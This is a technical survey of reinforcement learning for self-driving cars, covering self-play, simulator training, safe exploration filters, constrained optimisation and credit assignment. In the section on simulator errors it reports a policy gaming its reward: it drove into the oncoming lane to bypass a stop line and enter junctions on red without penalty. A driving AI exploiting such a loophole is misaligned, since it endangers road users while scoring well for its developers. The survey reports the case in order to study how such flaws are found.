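In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to repeat GIGAFLOW's success, with much worse results. They trained two similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. On one set of CARLA routes, the policies had driving scores of 30 and 29, against 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on 630 and 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. Unlike GIGAFLOW, they had also never trained on CARLA's maps. These differences make it hard to say what went wrong, but self-play alone clearly does not guarantee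 a good driver.

### Closed-loop training with AlpaGym

A simulator can also improve a model that has already learned from human driving. NVIDIA released AlpaGym for this purpose, connecting the AlpaSim simulator to a reinforcement learning program.

Training starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, such as NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. The model drives through scenes in AlpaSim, and AlpaGym then computes the reward and updates the network. Many drives run at once on different GPUs, so some can come from a slightly older copy of the network than the one being updated. NVIDIA advises developers to monitor how far apart the two copies are.

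The update uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) by default. The policy makes several attempts at the same scene, and GRPO treats an attempt as good if its reward is above the group's average, so it doesn't need a critic.

NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward:

reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

The weights determine how much collision risk the policy will accept in exchange for progress. If progress runs from 0 to 1, a manoeuvre that gains 0.1 of progress and raises the chance of a collision by one percentage point leaves the expected reward unchanged. No one would accept that trade-off on a public road. It does no direct harm in a simulator, but the trained policy can make the same trade-off in a real car. NVIDIA recommends adding reward terms for particular failures after developers have watched the simulated drives.

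When training ends, the developer exports the network and tests it in AlpaSim, without further updates, on scenes kept out of training. This applies the argument for a fixed policy. NVIDIA's guide explains how to run the process but gives no before-and-after scores, so it does not show how much closed-loop training helps.

### Paying for unfamiliar but safe plans

A model trained by imitation tends to produce a narrow range of paths, and exploring in simulation instead of on the road does not widen that range. Once those paths score well, a reward such as the PDM score does not encourage further exploration.

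*ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for unfamiliar paths. Its model predicts a path and generates the camera and depth images that the car would record along it. Because the model learned to generate images from human driving, its predictions should be confident for ordinary manoeuvres and uncertain for unusual ones. The program measures this uncertainty as the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over small patches of the image.

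Rewarding uncertainty alone would also reward unfamiliar but dangerous paths, such as one into a hedge, so the bonus goes only to paths that also have a high PDM score. Suppose the model proposes three paths for one scene. Two score 0.9, one of them familiar and one unusual. The third is very unusual but scores 0.3 because it passes too close to a cyclist. Without the bonus, GRPO treats the first two as equally good. The bonus raises the reward for the unusual path that scores 0.9 above that of the familiar one, and the path near the cyclist gets no bonus.

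The trained model scores 93.7 on NAVSIM. However, the safety condition is only as reliable as the PDM score, and nothing in a NAVSIM scene reacts to the car. Unusual paths are the most likely to surprise other drivers, so one could earn the bonus because a recorded driver held a steady course when a driver reacting to the car would have braked or swerved. A closed-loop simulator with realistic traffic could reveal such cases.

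### Simulator errors and physical differences

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that earns a high reward by exploiting a mistake in the simulator. Sisask and colleagues found an example in their simulator, which penalises a car for crossing the stop line at a red light but places the line only across the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to pull into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike their simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

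Earlier versions of the Tartu policy took sharp bends at impossible speeds, because the simulator put no limit on tyre grip. Sisask and colleagues then added friction and varied it between vehicles.

In GIGAFLOW, the policy eventually made so few mistakes that simulator bugs caused a large share of the remaining collisions and off-road events. Some maps had gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes, and the simulator counted a car that touched one as having left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and fixed the bugs they found.

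A developer can fix a simulator error and retrain without anyone getting hurt, but the error can be hard to notice. People look for a bug that causes false collisions because it lowers the score, while they can miss a loophole like the one at Tartu's stop lines because it raises the score during training. Sisask and colleagues found theirs when they ran the policy in a second simulator with a different rule.

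The policies also steered too much or too little in CARLA, the second simulator, and made no meaningful progress. In the Tartu simulator, the car at first turned exactly as far as the policy commanded, while CARLA's cars have more complicated dynamics. Sisask and colleagues fixed this with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy has to work across a range of them. They multiplied the steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, without giving the policy the factors. Since such a modest difference between simulators stopped the policies from driving, worn tyres or a heavy load on a real car could also cause trouble unless training covers the relevant range.

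Perception creates a larger gap. GIGAFLOW's policy receives positions from the simulator, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that an operational system would need much closer modelling of the sensors. Sheng and colleagues argue that no existing simulator faithfully reproduces how a scene responds to a planned path. The best version of DriveZero's camera policy scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8. On HUGSIM, where its actions affect what happens next, it completed an average of 54.5% of the route. The two results are not directly comparable, because HUGSIM includes deliberately extreme scenes and the policy had no training on it, but the NAVSIM score does not show that the policy is ready for the road.

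### Traffic that does not behave like people

Scripted traffic is predictable, and recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. Self-play avoids both problems but can produce drivers that don't drive like people. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, since a policy that maximises reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

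In CARLA, the Tartu policies sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards them. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved. A human driver would probably reverse or squeeze past. In self-play, the policy could practise such a standoff only against versions of itself, and the scripted car in CARLA did nothing to resolve it.

GIGAFLOW varies its simulated drivers widely so that human behaviour falls somewhere within the range. Another approach is to add some human driving data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares the two. With self-play on 100 maps, the policy had at-fault collisions in 28.9% of tests among rule-driven traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. With self-play on 10,000 maps and no human data, the rate was 3.2%. Training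 on more maps therefore prevented more collisions than adding human data to training on 100 maps. The collision rate does not measure whether a person in the next lane could predict what the car was about to do, which is the concern *SPACeR* raises.

Current benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether self-play helps. Xiaomi's team found that self-play barely improved DriveRL's nuPlan score and attributed this to the benchmark, where simple rules control the other vehicles. They still use self-play for the version that drives real cars, because it trains the policy on more natural interactions.

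### Situations nobody thought to simulate

A simulator contains only what its developers put in it and what emerges when those parts interact. In GIGAFLOW, self-play produced traffic jams and gridlock that nobody had scripted, and vehicles learned to make multi-point turns to get around accidents. But more training in a simulated world of moving boxes will not produce a flooded underpass or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

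TerraZero tests part of this problem on InterPlan, a version of nuPlan with difficult scenes such as roadworks, accident sites and pedestrians stepping into the road. Its policy scored 70.9 on InterPlan's standard set of 80 scenes, while the best earlier planner scored 63.7. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the policy scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress, so it was often safe but slow or stuck.

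Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hazards in InterPlan resemble those in their policy's training. The result is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to handle a hazard that someone has thought to simulate, but it is little help in judging how the same policy would handle one that nobody anticipated.

Exploring on the road would not fill this gap efficiently, because it does not make strange events more common. A fleet can find new situations while driving normally, and its developers can record them, rebuild them in the simulator and let the policy try thousands of responses there. Someone still has to recognise which recordings are worth rebuilding, and the car meets each new situation unprepared the first time, as would a policy that explored on the road.

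### Results on real vehicles

The most direct test of a policy trained in simulation is to put it in a car, as Xiaomi's team did with DriveRL on a small fleet in real traffic. They retrained it from scratch with self-play, using their own recordings only to set up the scenes and destinations. They also added the errors of the car's real perception software to the training, so the policy learned to drive with imperfect information. On the vehicle, separate software detects other road users and builds the map, and DriveRL controls the car.

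The team demonstrated the car on a crowded city road with dense traffic, a much harder test than Wayve's 250 m of private road. The demonstration shows that a policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning in simulation can control a real car among people. But the team does not report how far the fleet drove or how often a safety driver took over, so the policy could make a serious mistake every 50 km or every 50,000 km.

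Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their work on GIGAFLOW took place entirely in simulation, and that someone must apply methods for transferring policies to reality before making claims about the physical world. Sisask and colleagues have not yet deployed their policies in Tartu. Simulation can evidently supply most of the practice, but road tests with exploration switched off are still needed to establish how safe the resulting car is on a road.

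### Keeping the tested policy unchanged

The main practical reason not to change a policy after road testing is that the tests are slow. If a car drives n km without a crash, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its crash rate is below 3/n per km. Showing that it crashes no more than once per 829,000 km therefore takes about 2.5 million km without a crash, or 83 days for a fleet of 100 cars that each cover 300 km a day. If the policy updates every night, no version drives more than 30,000 km across the whole fleet.

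This is a strict way to count, since two versions that differ by one small update will usually drive almost identically. But a developer can't tell from the network's weights whether a particular update is an exception. An update that improves motorway merging can make the car worse at roundabouts, and only more testing will reveal this. Much of that testing can be done in simulation, which is another reason to release updates as distinct versions.

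Some vehicle approval rules also favour fixing the policy before deployment. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must determine whether a software update affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the approval authority may have to extend that approval or issue a new one. A network that changed itself after every drive would fit badly with this procedure, because each change to the driving policy could alter the behaviour that the authority had assessed. In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no federal authority approves the software in advance.

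Fixing the policy does not mean that the car can never consider an alternative. During training, DriveRL picks its actions at random from a probability distribution. In use, it takes the most likely action, so the exploration stops. Xiaomi's team also tested a version that looks ahead before acting. At each decision, the program draws up to 63 other actions from the same distribution and simulates the next second of driving for each. It scores each action by

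S = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(s₅),

which is the discounted reward over five simulated steps plus the critic's estimate of what follows. If a simulated crash ends the drive early, nothing after it counts. The car switches to another action only if its score beats the usual action's score by at least 0.03.

This lookahead raised DriveRL's average score over six nuPlan tests from 93.0 to 93.6 without changing the network. The gain is small, and the lookahead relies on the crude prediction that other road users will keep turning and accelerating as they already are. But it lets the car compare dozens of actions while performing only one, using a network that stays the same between drives.

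## Limiting exploration when a car learns in traffic

A policy that stays fixed after release cannot adapt to a new city or an unfamiliar kind of roadworks until its developer retrains it. Some researchers therefore want a car to keep learning while it drives, with restrictions on what it may try. A restriction can apply to the average outcome of many drives or to each action, and either a program or a person can enforce it. Most tests of these restrictions have been in simulation.

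### A limit on the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process measures safety separately from the reward. The designer defines a second number, the cost, which might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Training then tries to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ κ,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of a drive and κ is the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method, charges a price λ for each unit of cost. This price is the Lagrange multiplier. In each round, PPO updates the policy to raise J_R − λJ_C, and the program then adjusts the price:

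λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − κ))

The penalty weight rises when the latest drives exceed the limit and falls when they stay below it. The designer sets η, which controls how fast the weight changes.

Suppose that the crash limit κ is 0.01, the step size η is 1 and the penalty for a crash starts at zero. If an early policy crashes on 40% of its drives, the penalty rises by 0.39 per round. If speeding adds 0.2 to the return and five percentage points to the chance of a crash, training favors speeding until the penalty reaches 0.2/0.05 = 4. This takes 11 rounds if the crash rate stays at 40%. With 1,000 drives per round, the policy crashes 4,400 times before training starts to discourage speeding. A higher starting penalty would prevent some of these crashes, but it could also teach the car to stay parked.

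The limit applies to the policy that training is meant to end with, not to the earlier policies that drive the car during training. Even a policy that meets the limit can crash once in every 100 drives, because 99 harmless drives offset the crash in the average. Setting κ to zero doesn't solve this. The average cost can't fall below zero, so the penalty weight could never come down, and each crash would make staying parked score better relative to driving.

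### Forecasting the next violation

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested five constrained algorithms with and without a forecast of the next violation. They trained each policy for 3.84 million time steps in the MetaDrive simulator, using 5,000 scenes from either Waymo's driving data or nuPlan, and tested it on 1,000 others. Each time step in which the car crashed or was off the road added 2 to the cost.

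A small network makes the forecast. After each drive, the program works backwards through the recording and labels every state with the number of time steps until the next violation, up to 60. The network learns to predict that number as a set of probabilities, one for each two-step interval. The policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observation, but the forecast does not block any action.

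| Algorithm | Cost, Waymo scenes | Success, Waymo scenes | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

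Each arrow runs from the result without the forecast to the result with it. Only P3O improved on both measures in both sets of scenes, and its car still left the road in 9% of the Waymo scenes and 8% of the nuPlan scenes. Replaying the human drivers' recordings gave costs of only 0.16 and 0.07. The forecast is therefore a useful extra input for some algorithms, but none of these policies came close to the human drivers' results.

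Keswani and Bhattacharyya did not test the policies on a real car, which would have to detect violations with its own sensors. The simulator supplied lidar-like distances and recorded every violation exactly. When they added random noise to the distances, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, while the cost of CPO with the forecast stayed below 3. This test is limited because random noise on every beam does not reproduce a sensor that misses a motorcycle completely.

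### Checking each action before the car performs it

A filter, or shield, checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if the check fails. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two kinds of check on simulated robots. The first uses a learned estimate of whether a state is safe, which greatly reduced violations during training but offers no guarantee. The second allows the policy's action only if a simulation shows that the robot will reach a known safe state, and otherwise uses a fallback. This check is provably valid for the benchmark's toy car because the car is safe once it stops. Stopping in a motorway lane is unsafe, so a filter used there needs a better fallback.

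The filter in *Beyond Safe Execution* uses a safety margin h, such as the distance to an obstacle beyond a required clearance. It predicts the vehicle's motion along a proposed path and requires that at every step

h_{k+1} ≥ ρh_k,

where ρ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If ρ is 0.9 and 10 m of margin remain, the vehicle may use up at most 1 m in the next step. With 1 m left, it may use up only 10 cm. If the path fails the check, the program looks for a nearby one that passes.

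The guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction is. If the real margin can fall short of the required one by up to ε at each step, the total shortfall can approach ε/(1 − ρ). With errors of 5 cm and ρ = 0.9, that limit is 50 cm, which a clearance of 1 m would absorb. The proof also assumes that the program always finds a path that passes, and the calculation leaves out any obstacle that the sensors miss.

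Learning behind a filter creates a problem of its own. If the policy proposes steering into a barrier and the filter keeps the vehicle in its lane, the reward belongs to the filter's action. *Beyond Safe Execution* therefore trains the critic on the action that the vehicle performed and uses the correction as an example for the policy to copy. A further network estimates how much the vehicle will depend on the filter from now on:

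P = (1 − γ)(ι₀ + γι₁ + γ²ι₂ + …)

Here ι is 1 at steps the filter corrects and 0 otherwise, so P ranges from 0 to 1. Training lowers P, which favours early changes of position or speed over late corrections.

In simulation, a version that learned only from estimated returns needed corrections on 37% of steps after a million steps of training. Its training safety cost was 18.2, so the filter did not prevent every violation. The full method needed corrections on 0.7% of steps and had a safety cost of 0.18. On the real ground vehicle, the correction rate in one layout was 4.3% for the imitation-trained policy and 0.7% for the full method. With the filter off, the trained policy passed all 20 trials in each of the two training layouts and 19 of 20 in a new one, where a hand-written controller passed 17. These were obstacle courses, so the results are weak evidence about traffic, where the filter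 would also have to predict what other drivers will do.

### Nuro's CIMRL

*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned filter from the self-driving company Nuro. A separate program, such as a network trained on human driving, proposes a set of paths. Reinforcement learning trains a task policy to choose paths that make progress and a recovery policy to choose the path with the least risk. A risk critic estimates Q_risk(s, a), the expected discounted cost of choosing path a in state s.

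If at least one path has a risk below the limit, the program removes all the paths above the limit and the task policy chooses from the rest. Booher and colleagues illustrate this with five paths, of which the last two are too risky. Suppose the task policy gives the five paths probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The first three add up to 0.5, so the program removes the other two and doubles the remaining probabilities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If all five paths are too risky, the recovery policy chooses instead. It has only the same five paths to choose from, so the car may still crash.

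A hard cut-off can make the car switch abruptly between plans when a path's estimated risk hovers around the limit. CIMRL softens the cut-off by dividing each path's task value by a number that grows with the path's risk, so a path becomes less attractive before the program removes it.

In the Waymax simulator, the imitation network's most probable path led to a collision in 41.3% of scenarios. CIMRL reduced this to 16.8%, but the car left the road in 21.7% of scenarios, up from 14.2%. Booher and colleagues blame the remaining violations on the path generator, whose heading errors build up until its goals lie off the road. CIMRL cannot correct this when all the paths it can choose from are bad. GIGAFLOW's self-play policy collided in 0.4% of scenarios in the same simulator, although the two tests were not identical.

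Nuro also tested CIMRL on 30,000 difficult scenes of its own and reported the results relative to plain imitation, which it set at 100. With CIMRL, collisions fell to 82 and cases of getting stuck fell to 55. Adding paths from a hand-written planner cut the stuck cases further, to 17, but raised collisions to 88. These results come from simulation, with traffic that did not react to the car, although Nuro calls them "real world" in the table's title. Nuro then ran the policies on public roads but gives no crash or takeover rates for those drives.

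CIMRL learned in simulation, and a learned filter arguably has to start there. The risk critic can identify a dangerous path only after training on enough bad outcomes, so it is least reliable early in training, when the policy generates the most dangerous paths. It also relies on the car's perception and has to learn from experience how other road users will respond.

### Learning when a person takes over

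A safety driver can filter the car's actions without a model of the traffic. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, traces the idea from DAgger to HG-DAgger, in which the supervisor decides when to take control. A later method, HIL-SERL, combines takeovers with learning from reward. In most such systems, a person has to watch throughout, decide when to take over and supply the right action.

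In the reward-free method that Li and colleagues tested on campus roads, the program gives the driver's action a value of +1 and the policy's rejected action a value of −1 whenever the driver takes over. It then spreads these values to earlier steps by training the critic so that

Q(s_t, a_t) ≈ γQ(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),

leaving aside a term for entropy. If γ is 0.99, an action that leads to a rejected one 30 steps later gets a value of about −0.74. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the approach that made the takeover necessary as well as the final mistake.

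A takeover shows that the driver disliked what the car was doing, but not what would have happened without it. The rejected action gets −1 whether the driver prevented a fatal crash or was merely nervous. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a supervisor can't fully see what the policy is about to do and may interrupt a manoeuvre that would have recovered the situation. If the driver overlooks a cyclist, a dangerous action gets no negative label. In Li and colleagues' simulated training, some collisions still occurred even though a person was ready to take over.

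### Expert advice when the policy is uncertain

Abouelazm and colleagues used a program as the expert instead of a person. They trained a policy in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights. The policy used a camera and lidar, and controlled only the acceleration. The expert was CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, which has the exact position of every vehicle.

The policy's network has several output heads, each trained on a different part of the data. Each head predicts a range of possible returns for every action. Strong disagreement between the heads suggests the state is unfamiliar. A wide spread among the worst predicted returns suggests the action is risky even in a familiar state, for example because a building hides the cross traffic. If either measure exceeds a set percentile of its recent values, the car follows the expert for several steps. The policy then has to drive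 by itself for a cooldown period.

The best version used five steps of each and allowed advice for up to half of the training steps. In fairly dense traffic, it succeeded in 74% of test drives, compared with 67% for a policy trained without advice. In the densest traffic, it succeeded in 61%, compared with 55%. The other drives failed because the car collided, left the road or ran out of time. The gains in success rate are only about as large as the variation between runs.

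Advice given one step at a time brought no clear benefit, probably because a single step is too short to demonstrate a whole manoeuvre. Allowing advice for 75% of training reduced success to 64% and 47%, which is worse than with no advice, because the policy got too little practice without the expert.

These failures come from tests after training, so they do not show how many crashes the advice prevented during training. The trigger is also relative, so with a threshold at the 90th percentile and steady uncertainty, about a tenth of steps exceed it whether the junction is quiet or dangerous. No such expert exists for a real car, because a program that knew every vehicle's exact position and handled traffic well could drive the car itself.

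### SAFER: fine-tuning a planner as it drives

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the car takes a particular series of actions. Before the planner drives, the model learns from 22 million time steps in CARLA that include 30,566 collisions. Partly trained policies caused most of the collisions. A competent policy labelled every state with the action it would have taken.

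Ten times a second, the planner scores 270 possible plans for the next 1.6 seconds by

J = predicted return − 50ρ̄,

where ρ̄ is the predicted probability that a collision has already happened, averaged over the plan's 16 steps. A certain collision at the first step costs the full 50 points. At the ninth step it costs 25, because it counts in only eight of the 16 steps.

The planner then drives for another million steps, or 27.8 hours of simulated time, and the program updates the model every 256 steps. It adjusts the predictions of motion, reward and collision risk, which it can check against what happened. It doesn't update the long-term value estimates, because those came from the competent policy, which no longer labels the data. Half of each training batch comes from the original recordings, so that the model retains what it learned from them.

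This online stage reduced collisions with vehicles from 28.3 to 20.6 per 100 km and collisions with pedestrians from 12.7 to 8.8, as measured in 228 test drives. The driving score rose from 0.70 to 0.77 but did not improve in the two towns where the planner had never trained. Retraining with more pedestrian encounters lowered the collision rates to 16.0 for vehicles and 5.5 for pedestrians. The online stage itself would be unacceptable on a road. If the car averaged 3.3 metres per second, as the final version did in tests, it covered about 330 km during the stage. At the collision rates measured before and after the stage, it would have crashed roughly 100 to 140 times over that distance.

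The risk estimate was much better at predicting other drivers' crashes than the planner's own. In the last second before impact, it gave a probability above 0.5 to at least 95% of recorded collisions, but to only 4% of the final system's collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. This is partly because the planner avoids plans that the model rates as dangerous, so the crashes that remain are mostly ones the model failed to predict. The same problem affects any filter that relies on a learned risk estimate.

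It isn't clear that the online stage is needed. Qu and colleagues also trained DreamerV3, an existing algorithm, only on the recordings. Its driving score was 0.82 and SAFER's was 0.80, not a statistically significant difference. DreamerV3 hit pedestrians much less often than SAFER, at 1.1 per 100 km. Both systems received an exact overhead view from the simulator, and Qu and colleagues leave driving with real sensors to future work.

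### Waymo's check on a deployed policy

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based validation layer on board the company's robotaxis. The layer checks every path that the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop". Waymo developed the layer partly with reinforcement learning, but on the road it checks driving decisions. In safe learning, by contrast, a filter lets the policy try new actions, and the results change the policy.

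Waymo uses the layer on public roads but does not say how often it rejects a path or how many dangerous paths it misses. Waymo's safety record covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure how well the layer would work alone.

A safety check good enough for a deployed policy may be far too weak for one that explores. Suppose the safety layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If a well-tested policy proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 km, the layer lets one through every 10 million km on average. With an exploring policy that proposes one every kilometre, it lets one through every 100 km. Both figures assume that the layer's mistakes are independent of the policy's. If both rely on the same sensor data and a motorcycle is missing from it, the policy can propose a path into the motorcycle and the layer can approve it.

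## Delayed rewards, rare crashes and credit assignment

A policy is driving a car at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 20 m behind a van. Another car cuts in between them, leaving a gap of about 8 m, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The policy brakes just as hard, but starts half a second later. Its car covers 12.5 m in that time, so it needs 12.5 m more road to stop than the car in front, and the two collide. If the policy had stayed 50 m behind the van, the other car would have left a gap of about 23 m, and the same braking would have prevented the crash.

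When a car crashes because it was following too closely, the mistake may have begun a minute earlier. The algorithm has only a recording of several hundred time steps with a penalty at the end. Working out which decisions caused the penalty is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose the algorithm attributes the crash only to the car's actions in the last second. The car was already braking by then, so it could only have braked harder or softer. Braking at 8 m/s² in that second would have avoided the crash, so the policy learns to brake late and hard while still following the car ahead at 20 m. The car then crashes again on a wet road, where neither vehicle can brake harder than 5 m/s².

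### How discounting shrinks distant penalties

The discount factor γ multiplies a penalty that arrives k time steps later by γᵏ. At ten steps a second, the choice between 0.99 and 0.999 makes a large difference:

| Delay | Time steps | Share of the penalty left, γ = 0.99 | Share left, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 s | 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 60 s | 600 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 130 s | 1,300 | 0.0002% | 27% |

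On the 10 km trip with the exit at kilometre 8, the car arrives 130 seconds after the lane change. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the value of the arrival reward at the lane change to almost nothing.

A low γ can make a policy choose an action that is sure to cause a crash. If closing up on the van earns 2 points now and leads to a crash with a 10-point penalty 20 seconds later, the discounted penalty is only 1.3 points with γ = 0.99 and 10 decisions per second, so the policy closes up. With γ = 0.999 the discounted penalty is 8.2 points, and staying back is better.

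A higher γ also makes the return noisier, because it gives more weight to traffic events over the next few minutes, most of which have nothing to do with the action. If every time step adds independent noise with variance σ², the discounted sum has variance σ²/(1 − γ²). That is about 50σ² for γ = 0.99 and 500σ² for γ = 0.999, so the algorithm needs roughly ten times as many drives at the higher γ to estimate an average return equally well.

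The number of decisions per second also affects how much a delayed penalty counts, because γ applies once per step. With γ = 0.99, a penalty a minute away keeps 30% of its weight at two decisions a second, compared with 0.2% at ten, although the car reacts less often at the lower rate.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning trains the critic without waiting for the end of the drive. It moves the estimate for each state towards the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

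V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α( r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) )

The expression in brackets is the δ_t from PPO, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose that every estimate starts at zero, a crash gives a reward of −1, α is 0.5 and the program goes through each recording once from start to finish. After one crash, only the estimate for the last state changes, to −0.5. After a second crash along the same states, the estimate for the second-to-last state also falls. Each further crash extends the change back by one time step, so it takes 100 crashes to reach a decision made ten seconds earlier. Practical systems need fewer crashes because they go through the data several times and because a neural network that lowers its estimate for one state also lowers it for similar ones.

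*ScenePilot* (2026) uses this method to train a network that estimates a self-driving car's crash risk. The target for each state is

y_t = r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here Φ is the predicted risk, and r_t combines a collision signal with a term based on distance. When a scenario ends, the target is r_t alone. The predictions in the target come from an older copy of the network that changes slowly, which keeps the network from chasing its own latest errors. The distance term is there to stabilise training, because collisions were sparse even though a second policy was creating hazards on purpose.

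### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO estimates the advantage with generalised advantage estimation, which extends this idea by adding the δs of later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. At λ = 1 the estimate uses all the recorded rewards. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains, so the estimate depends on the critic's value estimate for the next state.

The choice of λ trades bias against variance. Suppose that closing up on the van earns an extra 0.05 but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash that costs 100. Ignoring discounting, closing up is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 on average, so the policy should stay back. If the critic rates a 20 m gap and a 50 m gap as equally good, λ = 0 gives an estimate of +0.05 every time. This error is bias, and more drives will not reduce it until the critic improves. With λ = 1, the estimate is +0.05 in 999 drives out of 1,000 and −99.95 in the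 other. The average is right, but the standard deviation is about 3.2, so it takes about 4,000 drives to bring the standard error down to 0.05.

A common compromise is λ = 0.95. With γ = 0.99, a δ that comes 100 steps later then has a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)¹⁰⁰, or 0.2%. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this only to 0.5%. In the crash behind the van, the policy is therefore penalized for its following distance almost entirely through the critic, which must already assign a lower value to a 20 m gap than to a 50 m one.

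Rare crashes make credit assignment hard to learn. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues point out that in safety problems the reward at most steps is zero and most of the critic's estimates still come from its random starting weights. Passing these estimates from state to state mostly spreads noise.

### One score for a whole path

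Many recent planners output a path several seconds long, and post-training gives that path a single score. GRPO turns the scores of a group of paths into one advantage for each:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) describes how a planner that outputs its path as a series of tokens applies the reward to the whole series, while a diffusion planner, which refines a path from random noise, applies it to the whole continuous path.

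The reward in *FIRE-VLA* (2026) shows what gets lost. The model predicts six positions at half-second intervals, and the reward is

r = 1 / (1 + mean squared distance from the human driver's positions).

A path that runs 1 m to the left of the human's at all six positions scores 0.5, and so does a path that matches the human's except for a 2.45 m swerve at 1.5 seconds. GRPO gives both paths the same advantage. If that advantage is negative, it discourages the five good positions in the swerving path as much as the bad one.

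Treating a path as one action is mathematically sound. Good positions also appear in paths that score well, so over enough samples the average update is in the right direction. However, individual updates are noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the path. A car also usually drives only the beginning of a path before planning again, but the score can depend on positions it will never drive through.

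Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem when every path in the group is bad. Four paths with rewards of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, as large as if their rewards had ranged from terrible to excellent. *FIRE-VLA* notes that ranking failed paths may not reveal a behaviour that avoids the failure, and adds corrective information from outside the group.

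Waymo's rater feedback score compares a path with alternatives that people have rated, but only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the positions in between can drift without affecting the score. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore train with a version that checks the path every second. They also sample two paths for each of eight intentions, such as turning left or slowing down, because GRPO can learn only from differences within the group of sampled paths. The score on scenes kept out of training rose from about 7.7 to 8.2. Versions that sampled only one intention per scene peaked lower and then got worse.

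### Giving credit to parts of a path

One way to divide the credit is to separate the decision from the path that carries it out. The model in *DriveMA* (2026) first states a manoeuvre and then draws a path. If it correctly chooses to change lanes but draws a path that goes straight on, a single low score would discourage the correct choice along with the wrong path. *DriveMA* computes a separate advantage for each, so the manoeuvre reward affects only the tokens that name the manoeuvre, and the path rewards affect only the path tokens. One of the path rewards depends on whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre.

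*Temporal GRPO* (2026), a paper on robot control, assigns credit separately for each stage of a task. It uses the term "credit aliasing" for cases where attempts get the same score even though some got further through the task than others. In driving, a car that changes lanes well but misses its exit would score zero, the same as a car that never changes lanes. Separate credit for each stage would reward the good lane change, although someone has to define the stages.

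The model in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) refines a 50-point path over several generation steps, and a discount of 0.6 gives more credit to the steps closest to the finished path. This divides credit among stages of computing the path, so it does not help identify which second of the drive was bad. The way the model varies its paths is more useful for that purpose. It adds smooth curves instead of separate noise at each point, so two samples differ in how the car drives and not merely in how much the line jitters.

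*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to generate candidate paths and another to score them. Reinforcement learning trains only the scoring network, which outputs one number per path, so a single reward is used to correct that number instead of dozens of coordinates. The car also keeps to its chosen path for eight time steps, and only the steps at which it chooses a path receive credit. If it chose a new path at every step, a drive would contain small pieces of many paths, and its final reward would be weak evidence about any of them.

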